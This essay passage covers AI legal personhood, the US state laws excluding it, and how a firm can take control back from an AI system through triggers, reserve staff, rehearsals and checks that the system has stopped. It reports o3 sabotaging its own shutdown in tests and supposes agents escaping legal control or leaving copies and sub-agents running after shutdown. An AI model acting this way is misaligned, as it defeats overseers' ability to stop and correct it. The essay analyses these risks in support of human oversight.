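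Nobody yet knows whether legal personhood would make AI systems more accountable. AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), an essay in favor of keeping the option open, says much more work is needed to find out when legal incentives would influence an AI system. Arbel and colleagues cite tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the researchers told them they would never run again. This suggests that some models act as if continued operation matters, so a penalty that threatened it could influence them. It also suggests that a severe threat may provoke resistance instead of obedience.

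If AI persons could vote, a company could copy one a million times and win almost any election. Limiting their legal status to property and contracts would avoid that, but an agent could still abandon one AI person after a court judgment against it and start another. Arbel and colleagues reply that registering and funding each new A-corp costs money. That would deter an agent only if the cost were large compared with the judgment, so the law would probably have to require a minimum amount of capital.

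AI persons might also accumulate great wealth, since they don't retire or die. At 7% a year, $1 million grows to about $29 million in fifty years. Arbel and colleagues respond that someone will receive the profits of automation in any case, possibly a few AI companies, and that governments could tax A-corps and share out the money. Voters could also keep AI out of critical industries. This is a good answer as long as voters keep their power, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt that they will.

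Wealth could also weaken an agent's incentive to obey the law. In the earlier example, an agent with property and a 10% chance of escaping does better by obeying. If its savings raise that chance to 30%, it does better by trying to escape again. Arbel and colleagues answer that courts can seize assets they can see, and that other A-corps that benefit from an orderly market would help stop a rogue one, but both answers assume that someone notices the problem in time.

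### The exclusion laws

Four American states have enacted exclusion laws, which declare that AI systems are not legal persons. The table gives the operative words from the Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* and the code section published by the Utah Legislature (2024). The Tennessee entry paraphrases the summary on the legislative tracker FastDemocracy.

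| State | What the law provides | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2022 | AI "shall not be granted personhood in the state of Idaho" | Forbids granting personhood |
| North Dakota, 2023 | "Person" does "not include environmental elements, artificial intelligence, an animal, or an inanimate object" | Defines a word in the state code |
| Utah, 2024 | A governmental entity "may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" AI | Binds public bodies, including courts |
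| Tennessee, 2026 | "Person" excludes AI, algorithms, software, computer hardware and machines | Defines a word in the state code |

AI was an afterthought in the first of these laws, Idaho's. Liebman reports that its sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned colleagues about orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The bill passed the House by 50 votes to 17 and the Senate by 30 to 5, months before the release of ChatGPT (Idaho Legislature, *House Bill 720*, 2022). An early draft of the North Dakota law would have denied personhood to corporations, though it would not have revoked the status of existing ones.

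None of the four laws expressly bars AI from serving as a director, officer or manager. This is most surprising in Tennessee, where House Republicans' *Bill Responds to AI Chatbots on ballots, robot CEOs, and tragic deaths* (2026) lists the appointment of AI-powered robots as chief executives among the reasons for the bill.

Laws that deny AI systems legal personhood may indirectly affect which positions they can hold. If a state's company law opens a position to any "person", as Delaware's does for managers of LLCs, a definition of "person" that excludes AI confirms that an AI system can't fill it, though courts would probably have reached that result anyway. Utah's law defines legal personhood to include obligations as well as rights, so it might stop a court from holding that an AI system owes a director's duties. But it binds public bodies, so a Utah company could call its software an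 "operations manager" without violating it.

The exclusion laws don't clearly stop either 2026 design, because the legal person in both is a company. AI Frontiers also points out that these laws leave open whether non-persons may run a corporation. Linda Halsey, whose article Liebman cites, thinks Idaho should repeal its ban on AI personhood because the ban conflicts with the personhood of companies that operate through AI.

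### Whether the laws came too early

Legislators in 12 states have introduced such bills since 2022, and Oklahoma's House passed one by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026. In The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit*, Tony Rost, who runs an organization called The Harder Problem, objects that none of the laws or bills has an expiry date or a procedure for reviewing new science. He proposes that they either expire after ten years unless lawmakers renew them or require a review if a body such as the National Academies finds that the science has changed. AI Frontiers instead favors narrow bans, for example on AI voting or AI-human marriage, and small trials of limited legal status.

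Some of this criticism fits the pending bills better than the laws in force. The Ohio and Missouri bills declare that AI is not sentient, which is a scientific question that a vote can't settle. The four enacted laws, as worded, deny AI a legal status without addressing whether it is sentient. They also change little for now, because AI systems had no legal rights or duties before these laws passed.

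Laws against AI personhood, such as those in Idaho and Utah, mainly stop judges from recognizing AI persons case by case. Supporters can reasonably say that a change this large should come from a legislature. Liebman disagrees and urges courts not to leave questions of personhood to lawmakers, whose debates in Idaho and Utah relied on misinformation. The Nonhuman Rights Project's *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025), which challenges Utah's law as vague and unconstitutional, was still pending in mid-2026.

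Legislatures can repeal these laws, but the laws have made it harder to reconsider AI personhood. If something like an A-corp with its own liability proved useful, its supporters might first have to persuade lawmakers to vote for what opponents would call AI rights, even if the bill only helped victims collect damages. Rost's ten-year limit would make such a change easier while still keeping courts from creating AI persons in the meantime.

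## What returning control to humans should require

If Brensing's experiment with an AI-run company ended, a human-controlled holding company would take over. It would have the right to replace the AI system, but it might not have anyone who knew how to do the system's work. Returning control means transferring decisions from an AI system back to humans who can carry them out, which takes much more than the power to switch the system off.

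### What a switch leaves undone

Knight Capital, an American stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 because of software that its staff took 45 minutes to stop. The software was an ordinary program for sending orders to stock exchanges, not AI. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order on the case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician forgot to copy an update to one of eight servers. That server still held code Knight had stopped using nine years earlier, and customers' orders triggered it. The code turned 212 of those orders into more than 4 million trades.

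Staff could presumably have disconnected the program at any time, but Knight had given them no guidance on when to do so, and they looked for the fault while the orders kept going out. One attempted repair removed the update from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old code there too. When the orders stopped, Knight held about $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy and owed about $3.15 billion of shares it hadn't meant to sell, and switching off the program could not undo those trades.

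Even a system that works well can be hard to remove. In March 2026 the Pentagon got six months to stop using Claude, after Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) quotes a Pentagon official who had warned the defence secretary about depending on one software provider "without another alternative". Swapping models on a classified network takes minutes, according to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, but retraining the people who relied on the old one takes much longer. Air Force Times' *Hegseth wants Pentagon to dump Claude* (2026) reports that some users were deliberately slow to switch and others were preparing to return to Claude after the dispute. In Fine Day Radio's *Military resists Pentagon order to drop popular AI tool despite security concerns*, one official said staff now used Excel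 for data searches that Claude had handled.

People who like a tool probably exaggerate the harm of losing it. But Claude was only an assistant in these accounts, and humans still held every position, so replacing an AI manager would presumably be harder.

### Who removes the system, and when

Someone needs written authority to remove the AI system without asking the board first, and a deputy needs the same authority for nights and holidays. In the wholesaler's warehouse, where an AI system sets shifts and buys stock, the finance chief might be a better choice than the managing director, who signs the system's orders and may be slow to admit that they were bad.

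Financial law already has a version of this requirement. The European Union's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, makes banks, insurers and other financial firms plan how they would stop using the outside technology providers that support their most important services. The European Commission's more detailed *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1773* (2024) requires these firms to put a particular senior manager or role in charge of monitoring the contracts with those providers.

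The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets stricter duties for firms that trade by algorithm. Their compliance staff must always be in contact with whoever can operate the emergency stop, and the firms must test whether people can reach each other outside trading hours. Under a similar rule, a warehouse whose AI system runs its email and phones would need another way to reach the finance chief.

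The finance chief also needs to know in advance what should trigger a removal, because people in an emergency tend to keep looking for an explanation, as Knight's staff did. DORA requires contracts to let a financial firm leave if, for example, the provider seriously breaks the law or proves careless with data. Under the trading rules, the system shuts down automatically after a strategy has repeated a set number of times, and it stays off until a designated employee turns it back on. Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails about the fault before the market opened, and nobody acted on them. An automatic stop is therefore safer than an alert wherever a fault could do serious damage within an hour.

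In the warehouse, the triggers might include an attempt to exceed the spending cap, a payment that nobody can match to an order, or two hours without contact. A dispute with the vendor should also be a trigger, since the Pentagon's problem began with a contract, not a malfunction.

Triggers also cause false alarms. Suppose a trigger stops the warehouse system ten times a year, but only one stop is for a real fault. If each needless stop costs $3,000 and the real one prevents a $200,000 loss, the trigger is worth having. But after nine false alarms, staff may override the real one. Partial stops reduce this problem. For example, the finance chief can take away the system's power to buy while leaving it in charge of shifts. Blycha and colleagues similarly suggest narrowing an agent's authority where ending it would cause large losses.

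### Accounts, passwords and records

When Luna, the AI system running a San Francisco shop, went offline in June, the employee on duty couldn't take a payment. The warehouse would have the same problem on a larger scale if its AI system held the only passwords. The finance chief needs administrator access to the bank account, payroll, supplier websites, email and door locks, through a login that the AI system can't use or change. Somebody has to list these accounts before an emergency. When one happens, the finance chief should block payments first, since money is usually the hardest thing to recover.

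People taking over also need the records. DORA requires contracts to provide for the return of a financial firm's data in an easily accessible format, even if the provider goes bankrupt. But past orders won't show that one supplier gets paid early because it delivers on Sundays. Whenever the system makes an unusual arrangement, it should record the reason in a file that humans keep. A daily printout of the next day's shifts, expected deliveries and unpaid bills would let staff run the warehouse on the first morning after they take over.

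### Contracts and orders in progress

A company may still be bound by what an AI system does after its authority ends. As Blycha and colleagues explain, a company that has presented an agent as authorized can remain bound to outsiders who deal with the agent in good faith and haven't heard that its authority has ended. Suppose the finance chief stops the warehouse system at 9:00, but a second program set up by that system orders $4,000 of garden chairs at 9:40. The supplier can probably insist on payment, so the wholesaler should notify its suppliers immediately.

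Blycha and colleagues propose a faster kind of notice. Each agent would carry a digital credential, which the supplier's software would check before accepting an order. The software would reject the credential once it received notice that the company had revoked it. Without that notice, it would still reject the credential after it expired. If credentials lasted an hour, the wholesaler's exposure would last an hour at most, but only with suppliers that had agreed to check them.

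Somebody then has to go through the orders already placed. European trading firms must be able to cancel all their unexecuted orders at once, although ESMA (2017), the EU's markets regulator, doesn't require a single button for it. Cancelling doesn't undo completed trades, which were Knight's main problem, so firms must also plan how to manage those. The wholesaler could cancel furniture that hasn't shipped and try to return or resell what has arrived. It should honour the shifts it has promised its workers, even if the system planned them badly.

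Bank failures show how important it is to keep contracts and staff in place. American regulators closed Silicon Valley Bank on a Friday in March 2023, and it reopened the following Monday as a temporary "bridge bank". The government's deposit insurer reportedly offered employees 45 days of work at one and a half times their pay, because it needed people who knew the bank. In the EU, a failing bank's business partners generally can't end their contracts just because the authorities have stepped in, as long as the bank meets its obligations.

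A warehouse has no such protection unless it negotiates for it. One term worth copying from DORA, as quoted by Unified Compliance, is a transition period in which the provider keeps delivering its service. That suits a planned change of vendor, but after a serious fault the wholesaler would want the vendor's data and technical staff without the AI system's decisions.

### Staff who still know the work

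The best-known evidence that people lose skills by working with AI comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths that may become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In the three months before the centres introduced an AI detection tool, the doctors found at least one such growth in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI. The study wasn't randomized, so a change in the patients or the season could explain some of the drop.

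A newer trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before using AI and in 27.2% after stopping. The seven less experienced doctors found more while using AI, but their results afterwards were not clearly different from before.

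This is reassuring but not conclusive. The experienced doctors' results are also statistically compatible with a fall to about 23%, which would be nearly as large as the Polish one. AI hadn't improved their detection, so they may never have come to rely on it. And the doctors in both studies kept doing colonoscopies, whereas a warehouse planner whose job goes to an AI system stops planning.

Pilots are a closer comparison, since they may have to take over suddenly from a system that does most of the flying. In 2009 the autopilot of Air France Flight 447 switched itself off after ice blocked the speed sensors. The pilots stalled an aircraft that could still fly, and all 228 people on board died. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a simulator. Their ability to control the aircraft by hand was mostly intact, even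 when they rarely practised it. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognizing that an instrument had failed.

Managing a warehouse is almost entirely mental work, so reserves need practice in making decisions as well as knowledge of the software. Since 2013 the American aviation regulator has encouraged airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions are suitable. The wholesaler could likewise have two of its supervisors spend half a day each week deciding real orders and shifts before they see the system's answers.

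### What two people can keep running

Suppose the warehouse system makes 2,400 decisions a week, most of them too small to reach the managing director. At six minutes each, people would need 240 hours a week to make them, which is full-time work for six staff at 40 hours each. The two reserves could supply 80 hours, enough for 800 decisions, and would have to drop, simplify or delay the other 1,600.

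To choose which decisions to leave with people, the wholesaler can ask how much harm would follow if nobody made a decision for a week, and whether a crude rule would do nearly as well as a person. A decision about a broken forklift can't safely wait, and no simple rule covers it, so a human should keep making it. For most products, though, repeating the usual order works tolerably well for a few weeks.

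| Type of decision | Normal number per week | What the reserves do | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety, wages and payments | 100 | Make all 100 | 10 |
| Delivery problems and complaints | 250 | Make all 250 | 25 |
| Shifts and absences | 300 | Repeat last month's rota and decide 150 changes | 15 |
| Reordering stock | 1,000 | Repeat usual orders and decide on 150 important products | 15 |
| What to pick or unload first | 700 | Go by order of arrival, with 100 urgent exceptions | 10 |
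| Warnings, staff reviews and new products | 50 | Delay all 50 | 0 |
| Total | 2,400 | Make 750 | 75 |

The reserves can use the remaining five hours to brief each other. Some products would run out, and next-day delivery might take three days. The wholesaler should agree on this lower level of service with its main customers beforehand, so that a late delivery doesn't break a contract.

The plan has little slack. If one reserve falls ill, the other can make 400 decisions, enough for the first two rows of the table but little else. If the reserves are out of practice and take nine minutes per decision instead of six, together they can make only 533. Delayed decisions would also pile up, reaching 650 after 13 weeks. Two people working at full capacity can probably manage for a few weeks, so the plan needs a date by which the wholesaler will restore the system, replace it or hire more staff.

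### Rehearsals

A company can't know whether its reserve staff need six minutes or nine until they try. The wholesaler could have them run the warehouse for one day every three months, while the AI system records what it would have done but can't act. This would reveal missing passwords as well as slow decisions. An expected rehearsal on a quiet day will make the plan look better than it is, so some rehearsals should come without warning in busy weeks.

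Rehearsals can cause accidents. Ten months before its disaster, Knight used test data in a weekend exercise, and one of its trading desks was still using the data when the market opened on Monday. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. Each rehearsal should therefore end with a check that every system is back to normal.

Outsiders should also examine the plan. The largest American banks have to write "living wills", which explain how they could fail without a government rescue or wider damage. In April 2016 regulators rejected the plans of five of the eight biggest banks, although all five had large legal departments and had been writing them for years. An insurer could examine a warehouse's plan more cheaply than a regulator could, and would have a financial reason to be strict.

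### Confirming that the system has stopped

Knight thought it had retired the code that ruined it. An AI system could similarly leave behind a scheduled payment, a copy of itself or other agents it had started. Blycha and colleagues note that stopping an agent may require stopping each of its sub-agents too. The company's logs may not show all of these, especially if the AI system wrote them.

European trading firms have to compare their logs with records from exchanges, brokers and other outside parties. The wholesaler could ask its bank, suppliers and payroll provider for records of everything done in its name since the shutdown. Someone who neither ran the system nor works for its vendor should make these requests.

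Blycha and colleagues would record both when an agent loses its authority and when it stops acting. If the warehouse system lost its authority at 9:00 and placed its last order at 9:47, somebody must examine everything it did in those 47 minutes. A second check after the end of the month would catch tasks that run only monthly.

### Conditions for restoring it

Before restoring the system, the wholesaler should know what went wrong and whether similar faults remain. The SEC found that Knight had responded too narrowly to earlier incidents, acting only to prevent the same problem from happening again. If the warehouse system misread a seasonal trend in garden furniture, the vendor should also test it on other seasonal goods, such as Christmas decorations.

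The system can then return in stages, first setting shifts and later buying stock under a lower spending cap. A short trial proves little, because a system that makes a serious mistake once in every 1,000 decisions would still get through a day of 480 decisions without one 62% of the time. It would get through a week of 2,400 decisions without one only 9% of the time. A week without serious mistakes is therefore fairly good evidence that the system makes them less often than that, provided somebody checks the decisions carefully enough to notice a mistake.

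Tired reserves and complaining customers will create strong pressure to hurry. John Schulman's proposal in *Keeping Humans in the Loop* that people should have to show they understand an action before they approve it would be useful here. Whoever approves the restoration should be able to explain the fault to someone outside the company, such as the insurer. The wholesaler may also decide not to restore everything. If repeating last month's rota caused few problems, the company may not need AI to schedule shifts.

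### What present law requires

The European rules for finance already contain much of this, but they don't apply to an ordinary warehouse.

| Requirement | Financial firms using outside technology providers (DORA) | Firms trading by algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Named person | Senior manager or role monitors important contracts | Designated staff can reach the emergency stop |
| Triggers | Contract must list grounds for leaving | Automatic stop after a set number of repeats |
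| Work in progress | Transition period with the old provider | Plan for open orders and existing positions |
| Trained staff | Enough skill to oversee the provider | Training in the continuity plan |
| Rehearsals | Periodic tests of the exit plan | Yearly tests |
| Confirmation | No specific rule on whether the system has stopped acting | Logs checked against outside records |
| Restoration | No specific rule | Designated employee turns the system back on |

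DORA requires a bank to be able to move a service to another provider or back in-house, so the bank can comply by replacing one AI system with another, without returning control to humans. The bank must keep the skills to oversee the provider, but these may not include the skills to do the provider's work.

The EU's AI Act will require high-risk systems, including many that manage workers, to have a stop button or something similar, but it won't require employers to keep staff who could take over. California's SB 947 requires a human to check some dismissals, but an employer can comply even if it can't manage its workers without AI. Ohio's bill would void an AI manager's appointment but doesn't provide for anyone to do the AI's work. Trained reserves, rehearsals and independent confirmation for the warehouse are therefore proposals rather than specific legal requirements, though a director's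 ordinary duty of care might sometimes require a backup plan.

### What reserves cost and who should pay

Reserves cost much less than the staff an AI system replaces. If two supervisors each practise for four hours a week at $40 an hour, the wholesaler spends $16,000 over a 50-week year. Four days of slower service during rehearsals might cost another $4,000. Six full-time planners at the same wage would cost $480,000 a year.

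A company may still decide against them. Suppose that in a long outage the reserves would save the wholesaler $200,000 and save its workers and customers another $300,000. If the reserves cost $20,000 a year, the company gains from them only when the annual chance of such an outage is above 10%. When everyone's losses are counted, they are worth having if that chance is above 4%. At 6%, the company will sensibly skip the reserves, and other people will bear most of the harm. This gap between the company's losses and everyone's is the best justification for a legal requirement, and it is wider for a hospital than for a seller of garden furniture.

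The company should normally pay for returning control to humans, since it keeps the savings from using AI. The vendor should have to help with the handover at a price fixed in the original contract, because a vendor has little reason to be generous once it has lost the customer. DORA similarly requires providers to help with incidents for free or at a cost agreed beforehand. Public money makes sense where the public needs a service that can't cover the cost, such as a small rural hospital.

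Small companies could also share reserves. If 20 similar warehouses jointly paid for six trained people, a warehouse whose system broke could borrow all six and run a full service. But if all 20 used the same model and it failed everywhere at once, each would get 12 hours of help a week, enough for 120 decisions. The pool would work best among companies that use different models.

### When return becomes impractical

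Returning control to humans is impractical when an organization would fail before they could learn to run it. If the wholesaler can survive six weeks of bad service but needs four months to hire and train planners, it can't safely turn off the AI unless it keeps planners in reserve. Growth can cause the same problem by leaving too few reserves for the work. If AI lets the wholesaler expand to 24,000 decisions a week, two reserve planners can handle only 3% of them, and it would need 20 to keep handling a third.

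Some work is too fast for people to do, however many are employed. Nobody could send orders to stock exchanges by hand as fast as Knight's software did. A trading firm can stop trading, so an emergency stop protects it fairly well once it has a plan for its existing positions. But a hospital has to keep supplying medicines, and if its staff could no longer manage the supply, its only fallback would be a second AI system, preferably from another vendor and built on a different model. The second system would keep the medicines coming but wouldn't return control to humans.

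An organization may not notice when it passes this point, because experienced people leave one at a time and, as Kulveit and colleagues warn, nobody trains successors for work that AI is expected to do. Regular rehearsals would let a board track the share of essential decisions that the organization's people can still make. For services the public can't do without, a regulator could set a minimum share and stop organizations below it from handing more work to AI. This rule would sometimes delay a better system, so it should cover only essential decisions. It should also let humans be slower and less accurate than the AI system, since they would have to cope only until the organization repaired or replaced it.
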